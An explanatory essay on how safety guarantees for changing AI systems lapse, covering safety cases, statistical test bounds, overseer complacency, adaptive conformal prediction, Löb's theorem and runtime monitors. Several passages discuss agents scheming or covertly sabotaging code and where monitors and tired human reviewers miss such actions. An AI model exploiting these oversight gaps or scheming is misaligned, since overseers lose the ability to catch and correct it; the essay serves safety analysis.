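# Can safety guarantees for an adaptive system hold over time? Drift, complacency and the decay of oversight

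## What a safety guarantee claims and how it can lapse

A safety guarantee is a claim, backed by proof, test results or argument, that a system's risk stays below a stated level under stated conditions. Regulators rely on such claims when they license a reactor or certify an aircraft, and AI companies now publish them for some of their most capable models. Each guarantee has a particular date and covers a particular version of the system, but people go on using the system for months or years.

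The delay matters most for an adaptive system, one whose behaviour changes after approval through learning, retraining, updates, stored memory or new tools. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, count as adaptive even when the running copy learns nothing, because their developers keep modifying and replacing them. Many uses of these models also depend on human oversight, in which people monitor the system and can notice its errors and stop or correct them. The overseers change too, as they get used to the machine and lose practice at the work it has taken over.

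### Claim, evidence and assumptions

A guarantee consists of a claim, evidence for it, and assumptions about the version of the system, the environment it works in and the people who oversee it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a fictional firm, RobotCorp, which builds robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write its product code. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code. Half of the permitted probability is for harm that involves human malice. The other half is split between the agent's honest mistakes and its scheming (1 in 40,000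 each), with scheming meaning the covert pursuit of an aim the firm does not share.

For evidence on scheming through product code, RobotCorp would need tests of what the agent can do, robots whose physical limits hold whatever the code contains, and a review process that catches bad code before it enters a product. The argument assumes a specific model version, set of permissions and scaffold, the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its actions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the agent must stop adding code until someone has validated it again. The draft by Barrett and colleagues shows what a finished argument would have to contain. Most of the evidence does not exist yet, and they do not argue that the agent is safe to use today.

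Engineers call an argument of this kind a safety case. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, follows a British defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and engineers in many fields now draw the argument as a diagram that breaks one safety goal into smaller ones. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system is scrapped. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for focusing on release, when a developer may call a model safe largely because tests have found nothing wrong.

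### Proofs, statistical bounds and judgements

How well a guarantee holds up over time depends on how its evidence supports the claim. A proof shows that a property follows by logic from a mathematical description of the system. Suppose engineers prove that a warehouse robot always stops short of an obstacle, given brakes of a certain strength and a distance sensor with an error below two centimetres. If the brakes wear below that strength, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the robot. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that engineers verify machines with learned components against models, specifications and assumptions from design time, but the machines then run in surroundings that nobody can fully anticipate.

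A statistical bound comes from sampling. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with that rate would pass all *n* trials only about 5% of the time. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, they need roughly 30,000 trials without a failure. The bound assumes that the trials resemble later use and that the tested system is the one in service. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to include such assumptions whenever they use the bound in a larger argument, and they warn that tuning an alarm threshold on test data does not make the threshold a formal guarantee.

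An argued judgement rests on evidence that no formula combines. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) judged that its model Claude Opus 4 carried a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company cited the model's unreliability on long tasks, its poor ability to conceal its actions, an audit that looked for dangerous goals, and the monitoring around it. It gave no probability because its staff did not think they understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one. Putting a number on a judgement does not make it a statistical bound. RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 looks like such a bound, but Barrett and colleagues list among the open objections to their own draft that it contains no derivation of the figure and no assessment of how confident anyone should be in it.

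### Four ways to lapse

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, states, "A deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure." Even if nobody breaks a rule, a claim can lapse because the system, its environment or its overseers change, or because the evidence turns out to be weaker than people thought.

A safety guarantee can lapse when the system changes. Developers retrain models on new data, often by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Operators increasingly train deployed models on their own traffic, according to *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), and an update meant for one subject can alter a model's answers in another. Other updates change how the product behaves without changing the model's weights, which are its learned parameters. For example, a provider might quietly adjust a safety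 filter or the rule that routes requests between models. *Silent Updates* (2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it and to the surface that users interact with, as when a provider swaps one model for another in mid-conversation.

An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, can change without an update from its developer. It may keep notes from one session to the next, pick up skills, or combine tools in ways that nobody tested. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent that picks a tool from a documented list, or adjusts to what a user has told it within one session, is behaving as its assessors expected. Memory that shifts its behaviour over months, or a use of tools that the provider did not foresee, takes it outside what they assessed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds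 that a change matters, whatever its origin, when it alters something on which the permission to operate depended.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4 shows how quickly an assessment can fall behind new models. Because small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, the company considered nearly every newly fine-tuned model outside the assessment until it had repeated at least part of the audit. Anthropic finished the main draft of the report in August 2025 and the final text in October. By then it had two newer models that the assessment did not cover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

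**The environment.** A computer-use agent, which works through the same screens as a human user, encounters redesigned menus, new permission prompts and altered tools. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives these changes as reasons to maintain an assurance after release. Engineers use the term "drift" for gradual change in a model, its inputs or its use that moves it away from the conditions under which it was assessed. A company's working habits can also drift away from its safety assessment.

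A safety guarantee can also lapse as soon as an unchanged system moves to a new owner. Google DeepMind published an argument that its AI could not cause severe harm by scheming, and Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse it for RobotCorp. DeepMind had written the argument for use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues concluded that "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment."

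**The overseers.** Psychologists have several names for the ways in which human monitoring weakens, and the names are easy to confuse.

- *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after a long run of good performance. On the usual definition, as Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report it, the poor checking must also lead to a failure. Some researchers find that circular and would rather compare how often people check with how often they ought to.
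- *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for evidence. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis and stops looking for confirmation is the example in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it.
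- The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on a monitoring task goes on. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study in 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a dispute, still open, over whether tired watchers get worse at telling signals from noise, grow more reluctant to report them, or stop attending for stretches of the watch.

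A vigilance decrement can set in within the first hour of a watch. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided after a machine has taken it over, develops more slowly and is harder to reverse with a rest break. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the strong claim that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Anthropic's judgement on Opus 4 also depended on human review. The company would have reopened it if models had come to do nearly all the work in some critical safety or security research function, with no human expert routinely reviewing that work closely enough to spot serious problems.

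A safety guarantee can lapse without any change to the system if people learn that the evidence for it was wrong. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Any safety argument that assumed the filters covered all use was therefore wrong from the start.

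Judgements of risk also change as incidents accumulate. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its six-month-old rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Residual harm

Changes in the machine and changes in its overseers can pull in opposite directions, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let the error rate *p* be the share of a system's actions that are harmful if nobody stops them. Let the catch rate *c* be the share of those harmful actions that the overseer notices and stops. The share of all actions that do harm in the end is then

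residual harm = *p* × (1 − *c*).

If a system has *p* = 1% and its overseer has *c* = 90%, then out of 100,000 actions, 1,000 are harmful, the overseer stops 900, and 100 get through, a residual harm of 0.10%. The developer then reduces *p* to 0.25%. The overseer sees far fewer errors, relaxes, and now catches only half of them. Of the 250 harmful actions, 125 get through, so residual harm rises to 0.125% even though the system makes a quarter as many errors as before.

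These numbers are invented, but they show how far oversight can decline before it cancels the machine's improvement. The overseer's miss rate, 1 − *c*, rose fivefold, from 10% to 50%, while the machine improved fourfold. If the catch rate had stopped falling at 60%, the two changes would have cancelled exactly, and at 70% the improved system would have been safer than the old one. If *p* drops below 0.10%, residual harm stays under its old level even when nobody is watching.

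The formula treats every harmful action as equally bad. It also gives a rate, so a system that people trust more and use ten times as often can do more total harm at a lower residual rate. The catch rate, *c*, depends on the kinds of errors the system makes as well as on the overseer. If an update removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, *c* falls even if the overseer is as alert as before. RobotCorp's draft safety case contains nearly the same quantity, the share of planted bad code that the firm's controls prevent or detect before it reaches a product. This share is measured for one version of the agent, and Barrett and colleagues had not yet set a target value for it.

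Whether *c* falls as machines improve is an empirical question. Controlled trials have measured catch rates for particular tasks, and theory supports more than one answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated tool. With the most informative tool, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the tool works, against 86.8% with the least informative one. But the organisation then no longer finds it worthwhile to keep its staff in practice, and when the tool first fails they detect only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0%. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so detection can collapse without complacency. The result depends on the costs and rates of forgetting chosen for the model. However, Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a more reliable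 machine made people more complacent only when they had other tasks to do.

A proof about a fixed component in a fenced-off work cell will not become outdated in the same way as a judgement about a coding agent that its developer updates every month. The question is therefore which claims a guarantee can hold for, over what period, and with what upkeep.

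## Mathematical results on guarantees for systems that change

Parts of this question have exact answers if someone can vouch for the assumptions. Older results mostly cover systems that stay the same. Newer results allow the inputs, the software or the reviewer to change, but their guarantees are weaker or require more information while the system runs.

### How much a clean record supports

Statisticians call the 3/*n* bound from failure-free trials the rule of three. For rare harms, it soon requires more testing than is practical. *Certified Control* (2021), which presents a safety design for self-driving cars, gives 275 million miles as the driving needed for 95% confidence that such cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, claimed about 20 million miles at the time.

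Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record predicts about the future. They took a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, and that the assessor has no prior opinion about that rate. The chance that the program runs for a further time *t* without failing is then

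*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*),

which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. A program with 1,000 good hours behind it has an even chance of another 1,000.

A similar calculation works for separate demands, such as requests to a model. Suppose the assessor initially treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *n* demands without a failure, the chance of *m* more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For *n* more it is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), again about one half. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance that the next one succeeds is 99.9%, but the chance that the next 10,000 all succeed is only 9%.

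Aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An assessor with no prior opinion would need to see a program run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years on one machine, before concluding that it had an even chance of lasting another billion. Prior evidence can shorten the test only if it is already strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To do so, the assessor must have put that chance at 46% before the test began.

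Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They thought its basic message still held, although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt shifts to the simulator and the software that decides whether each test passed. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what an assessor can claim, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

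### What an update does to the record

These formulas all assume that the system doesn't change. Strictly, *n* returns to zero at every update, even one that only fixes a fault. A repair can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. Repairs also improve reliability less as a program matures, because testers find the frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Eventually, a fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

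Machine learning makes it even harder to reuse evidence from earlier versions of a system. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), data from those versions probably can't support reliability claims about learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

Discarding the whole record still seems wasteful when engineers built the new version to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much of it an assessor may keep. Say the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Many sets of beliefs fit those two statements, and the method looks for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. If *c* here stands for the confidence that the new system is no worse, *a* for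 the doubt about the old system's limit and *b* for the limit itself, the worst-case expected failure probability before any test is

1 − (*c* − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − (0.90 − 0.01)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 11%.

This is so high because the remaining 11% of belief could all be assigned to a system that fails every time. Tests rule that out quickly. Ten clean tests bring the figure down to 0.5%, and 1,000 bring it to 0.104%. But no amount of testing takes it below 0.1%, the limit for the old system, since nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs implies that either system is better than that. This floor disappears if the assessor has grounds to think the old system may contain no faults. With 50% confidence in that, 10,000 clean tests reduce the worst case to 0.004%. Such a belief is plausible for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but it is hard to see what would justify it for a large neural network.

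Littlewood and colleagues proved that it is optimistic to assess a new system by starting from the assessor's beliefs about the old one and adding the new test results, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. The new version may have lost only the faults that testing would have exposed and kept those that tests seldom reveal. Passing the tests is then weaker evidence than it would have been for the old version. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 and the new one passes 100,000 tests. This method gives about 9 failures per million demands, but the worst case is 26 per million.

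Evidence can also carry over when the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car with fixed software that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under that assumption, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They left software updates to future work. Evidence would presumably carry over less well to a retrained network, because retraining can change the software's faults, while a change of season does not.

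Operators can also limit their exposure while the new record builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator deploys cars in stages and relies at each stage only on a cautious forecast for a limited period. Each stage completed without incident tightens the next forecast. A company that updates its software mid-stage has to decide again how much of the record still applies.

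### The arithmetic of many updates

Suppose that each update has a chance *q* of breaking some safety property, independently of the others, and that nobody repairs the property once it breaks. The property survives *k* updates with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 updates is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the property is more likely broken than intact after 69 updates. If checks before release stop nine out of ten such breakages, *q* falls to 0.1%, and the chance of surviving 100 updates rises to 90%.

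For any fixed *q* above zero, the chance of surviving an endless series of updates is zero. The chance can stay above zero only if the risk shrinks fast enough for its sum over all updates to be finite. If update number *k* carries a risk of 1%/*k*², the property has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. A risk of 1%/*k* shrinks too slowly, although the difference would matter much only after an astronomical number of updates.

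Repair can limit how much of the time a property is broken. If a property breaks once in 100 updates on average and engineers need two updates to notice and fix it, it is broken about 2% of the time, however long the series of updates runs. A developer who cannot promise that a property will never fail may still be able to promise such a limit, but only if the harm done before each repair is tolerable.

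The risk of passing an unsafe version accumulates when each version is re-tested. A test with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of passing a version whose failure rate is just over the permitted limit. If a developer tests 100 such versions, about five will pass, and the chance that none does is below 1%. The developer can limit this risk by fixing a total error budget, say δ = 5%, and giving re-test number *k* the share δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These shares add up to exactly δ over an unlimited series, so the chance of ever passing an unsafe version stays below 5%.

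A smaller share requires a longer test. To show that the failure rate is below *p* with an error of at most δₖ, a version must pass about ln(1/δₖ)/*p* trials without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the requirement grows like this:

| Re-test number | Permitted chance of a wrong pass | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 37,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 77,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 122,000 |
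| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 168,000 |

The thousandth re-test is less than five times as long as the first, so the scheme is practical wherever the first test was. It assumes fresh trials that resemble real use, a test that detects every failure, and a re-test for every change that matters. An unannounced change to a safety filter would not trigger a re-test.

### When the inputs change

A model can stay the same while the cases it meets do not. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the standard result on how much its error can then grow. Their *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) concerns programs that sort cases into two classes, for example a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now serves another. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the bound is

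error in new use ≤ error in old use + *d*/2 + λ.

The quantity *d* measures how different the two sets of inputs are for programs of the given type. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of such programs, between how often the two programs disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The term λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single program of the type could achieve. If the filter gets 2% of the old mail wrong, *d* is 0.10 and λ is 1%, then its error on the new mail is at most 2% + 5% + 1% = 8%.

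An operator can estimate *d* from unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on the right answers for the new cases. Suppose users keep receiving the same mail but change their minds about 30% of it. Then *d* is zero, so a monitor that checks only inputs detects no change, yet λ is at least 30%.

The theorem holds for every program of the given type at once, so a developer who retrains the filter within that type needs only its new error on old data to update the bound. But the sampling term grows with the richness of the type. For a fairly simple type, with a complexity score (VC dimension) of 1,000, the sampling term is still about 68 percentage points with a million unlabelled examples each of old and new data. For large networks the bound usually exceeds 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

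Conformal prediction avoids the problem by guaranteeing less. The system returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set contains the true answer in, say, 90% of cases. Engineers calibrate the system on examples with known answers, choosing a threshold that determines how many candidates the set includes. The guarantee requires later cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, as if someone had shuffled them all together.

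Small changes to the software can break this assumption. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained models and the questions fixed and varied only the temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, and the quantization, which rounds its numbers to save memory. When the settings were the same in calibration and use, the prediction sets from eight small language models contained the right answer on a hard multiple-choice test 90.2% of the time on average. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and in the worst case to 50.8%.

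On other tests, the same kind of mismatch did little damage or made the sets too conservative, so an operator cannot apply a standard correction. One remedy is to calibrate under all twelve combinations of settings and keep the most conservative threshold. This makes the sets larger, and the guarantee then holds for each of those twelve combinations but not for any others.

### Correcting the threshold as errors arrive

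Exchangeability is unnecessary if the system learns after each prediction whether it was right. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold move. Let α be the target error rate and α(*t*) the nominal rate that sets the threshold at step *t*. After each case the system applies the update

α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ(α − err(*t*)),

where err(*t*) is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ controls how fast the threshold reacts. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(*t*) by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

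Over *T* cases, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (*T*γ).

The proof is short. If α(*t*) falls below zero, the system returns every possible answer and cannot miss, so α(*t*) rises. If α(*t*) goes above one, the system returns an empty set and must miss, so α(*t*) falls. This keeps α(*t*) between −γ and 1 + γ, so the number of misses stays close to the target. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, which could even come from an adversary.

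With the settings above and a starting value of 10%, the bound is 181/*T*. After 10,000 cases, the average error rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%. After 1,000 cases it could still be as high as 28%, so the guarantee is of little use early on. Practical results are often better than the bound. *Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling the costs of AI agents, calibrated a fixed threshold on short conversations and then applied it to long ones. Coverage drifted to 98.8% against a 90% target, so the system rejected work needlessly. The adaptive update brought coverage back to 90.0%.

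*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as a weaker one, which holds on average over the stream of data. It does not cover any particular case, so it is the wrong kind of guarantee for a harm that nobody can accept even once. A system could meet a 90% target exactly by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. If a tenth of the cases come at night, it could also meet the target by being right on every daytime case and wrong on every night-time one.

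The method also needs prompt, accurate feedback. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) examines what happens when the outcome arrives τ steps late. With a delay of five steps, the result of case 1 adjusts the threshold for case 6, whose result adjusts the threshold for case 11, while case 2 adjusts the threshold for case 7. The process splits into τ separate sequences, each of which is updated only from its own cases. Applying Gibbs and Candès's bound to each sequence, the permitted deviation grows by a factor of τ. With a delay of 30 cases, the system would need 300,000 cases to guarantee what took 10,000 with immediate feedback. In simulations, the harm from delay depended on how long old errors remained informative, so a delay of ten steps could matter a great deal in one process and very little in another.

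Incomplete feedback does more harm than late feedback. If the update relies on a human reviewer who notices only half of the errors, it keeps the rate of noticed errors at the target, and the true rate settles at about twice the target. As the reviewer's catch rate falls, the true error rate rises while the monitoring figures stay on target. The update would get almost no feedback about covert sabotage by an AI agent, because such sabotage succeeds only if nobody notices it.

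### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system that designs its own successor might try to prove that the successor is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this plan, which they called the Löbian obstacle. They imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal theory *T*, that the action is safe. The agent tries to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It cannot check the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor is meant to find proofs that the agent has not found. So the agent must prove in *T* that whatever *T* proves is true.

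A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". If *T* can prove "□φ implies φ" for some statement φ, then *T* can prove φ. The proof uses a statement ψ that is equivalent to "□ψ implies φ". Any proof of ψ could be turned into a proof of φ, and *T* can verify this, so *T* proves that □ψ implies □φ. If *T* also proves that □φ implies φ, then it proves that □ψ implies φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ and therefore φ.

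Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. A theory that could prove that everything it proves is true would also prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove any action safe. A consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic therefore cannot give the agent this assurance.

An agent can still trust a successor with a weaker theory. Suppose level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and each higher level adds the principle that whatever the level below proves is true. An agent at level 10 can then approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, and so on. After ten generations, the agent is at level 0 and cannot approve a successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions in which the chain of successors never ends, but they had to weaken what each agent proves about its goal or use rather artificial theories.

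Another way around the problem is to use probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues presented logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It comes to trust its own future probabilities, meaning roughly that it defers to them when it learns what they will be. This holds only in the limit, and the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes.

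Engineers can also seek narrower guarantees. Löb's theorem rules out blanket trust in a theory's proofs, but a system may well prove one specific property of one program, for example that it never sends a motor a speed above a fixed limit. A successor can also submit each proof to a small, fixed checker before it acts. The hard part is writing down the property. No one has a formal definition of "does not scheme" that a checker could apply to a neural network.

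In practice, a self-improving system would more likely accept changes based on test results. The shrinking error budget applies here too, but it must count every candidate the system tests, including those it discards. If the system generates 1,000 unsafe candidates and adopts any that pass a test with 95% confidence, about 50 will pass. The budget also stops working if the system can learn from the test cases, because the trials then no longer resemble later use.

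### A fixed envelope around a changing learner

Another approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, is to let the learner change freely and prove properties of the components around it. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues include in their scheme for robots and vehicles, a learned controller normally drives the machine. A monitor watches it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the machine comes close to breaking a safety rule. Shielding is a similar mechanism that blocks individual unsafe actions but otherwise leaves the learner in control.

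The proof uses a set of states from which the verified controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor permits an action only if the machine will still be in that set afterwards under every disturbance the engineers have allowed for. The proof covers every action the learner might propose, so retraining the learner does not invalidate it.

Suppose that the warehouse robot from the earlier example moves at *v* = 2 metres per second, brakes at *a* = 2 metres per second squared and takes 0.1 seconds to react. With a sensor error of up to 2 centimetres, it needs

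*v*²/(2*a*) + 0.1*v* + 0.02 = 1 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 1.22 metres

to stop. If the monitor starts the brakes whenever the sensor shows 1.22 metres or less, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle at this speed, however badly the learned controller behaves.

The guarantee fails when the numbers in the formula go out of date. Suppose worn brakes or a wet floor reduce the deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared. The robot now needs 1.55 metres to stop, but the monitor still triggers braking at 1.22. In the worst case the robot hits the obstacle at 1 metre per second, even though all the software works as designed. A learner can make this more likely if its training rewards speed, because it will tend to drive close to the monitor's threshold, where an error in the model of the world is most dangerous.

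A conservative way to account for this is to treat every violated assumption as a failure, a method Littlewood and Strigini describe for fault-tolerant computers. If a proof rules out harm as long as its assumptions hold, and they hold with a probability of 99.9%, the chance of harm is at most 0.1%. Suppose the chance that the robot's braking figure is wrong grows by 0.1 percentage points a month. After a year without a brake test, the bound has risen to 1.2%, and a new test lowers it again. Maintaining the guarantee therefore consists mainly of measuring the brakes, the floor and the sensor, however often the developer retrains the learner.

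The model of the world causes more trouble when it depends on perception. Zheng and colleagues note that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions introduce errors into the symbolic description that monitors use, such as a list of nearby objects and their positions. If a camera labels a crouching worker as a box, even a perfectly verified monitor will apply the rule for boxes. Zheng and colleagues want components to output "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so the rest of the system can respond.

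Envelopes work best for properties that a monitor can compute from measurements, such as speed, force or distance. They can also enforce simple limits on software, such as denying an agent access to a production database. But no known monitor can determine whether a thousand lines of an agent's code contain a subtle flaw, and no verified controller can write the code safely in the agent's place. Developers usually leave such decisions to a person.

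### A reviewer with limited attention

It seems obvious that a person who reviews more of an agent's actions will stop more of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer for whom this is false. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score and sends the action to the reviewer if the score is above a threshold. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

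*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge, using risk scores from fixed rules and a language model. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything.

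The result depends on how well the guard sorts the actions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches about half of them in a queue of 125 and about 65% in a queue of 80. If the guard shortens the longer queue by removing 45 harmless actions, the overall share of dangerous actions caught rises from about half to about 65%. But if it removes 45 actions at random, 36% of the dangerous ones skip review and the overall share drops to about 41%. When the guard sorts no better than chance, the safest policy in this model is to send every action to the reviewer, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

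Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to real people. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, gets no rest during the queue, and loses as much attention over a trivial request as over a difficult one. One person labelled all the actions. The exact percentages therefore mean little outside the simulation. But the model shows that the catch rate *c* in a safety argument can depend on the guard's threshold. An update that makes the guard more cautious sends more requests to the reviewer and so can lower *c*, even though neither the agent nor the reviewer has changed.

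## How engineers keep a safety case up to date

An engineer who makes a guard program more cautious may not know that a claim about a human reviewer depends on the old setting. Change impact analysis means finding which claims in a safety case a change puts in doubt. Much of the research on it builds on a method from Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001).

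Kelly and McDermid talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce about what made safety cases hard to keep up to date. Safety cases were long text documents that often left assumptions unstated, so engineers had to work out those assumptions before they could tell what a change affected. Standards required them to keep the documents current but gave little advice on how. Britain's 1994 railway regulations, for example, required operators to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate".

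### Drawing the argument

The method requires a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a tree of linked boxes. A *goal* is a claim, such as "the control system is safe". A *solution* is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Engineers divide each goal into smaller goals until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. They can add a *strategy* box to explain how they divided a goal. *Context* boxes hold information that a claim depends on, such as an aircraft's operating limits. *Assumption* boxes hold statements that the engineers accept without proof.

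A solid arrow runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow arrow runs from a goal to its context or assumptions. Context applies to the goal and everything below it. If engineers attach "dry runway" to a goal about braking, every test result under that goal counts as evidence only for dry runways.

Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The goal is for it to respond in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the code found a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response measured in separate tests was 2.4 seconds. The analysis assumes that the engineers know how long the processor takes to execute each instruction.

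### Damage and recovery

Maintenance has a damage phase, in which engineers trace what a change affects, and a recovery phase, in which they repair the argument. Kelly and McDermid mention six steps but number only five. In the reactor example, the steps go as follows:

1. *Recognise the challenge.* After the regulator has accepted the safety case, engineers discover a flaw in the tool that produced the figure of 2.7 seconds.
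2. *Locate it in the diagram.* They put a cross on the box for the timing analysis results.
3. *Trace the impact.* The cross spreads upwards to the claim of 2.7 seconds and casts doubt on the 5-second goal. The test result still supports that goal.
4. *Choose a repair.* The engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. Here they correct the tool and repeat the analysis. They also check whether the repair damages anything else, and if it does, they return to step 2.
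5. *Rebuild the argument from the top down.* If the new analysis gives 2.9 seconds, they restate the claim with that figure and link it to the new results.

The rules for step 3 are deliberately pessimistic. A challenge to a goal or a piece of evidence puts in doubt its links to the boxes above, below and beside it. A challenge to context reaches further, affecting every goal that uses the context and everything beneath those goals. The engineer then decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid recommend that whenever engineers decide a box is unaffected, they write down why.

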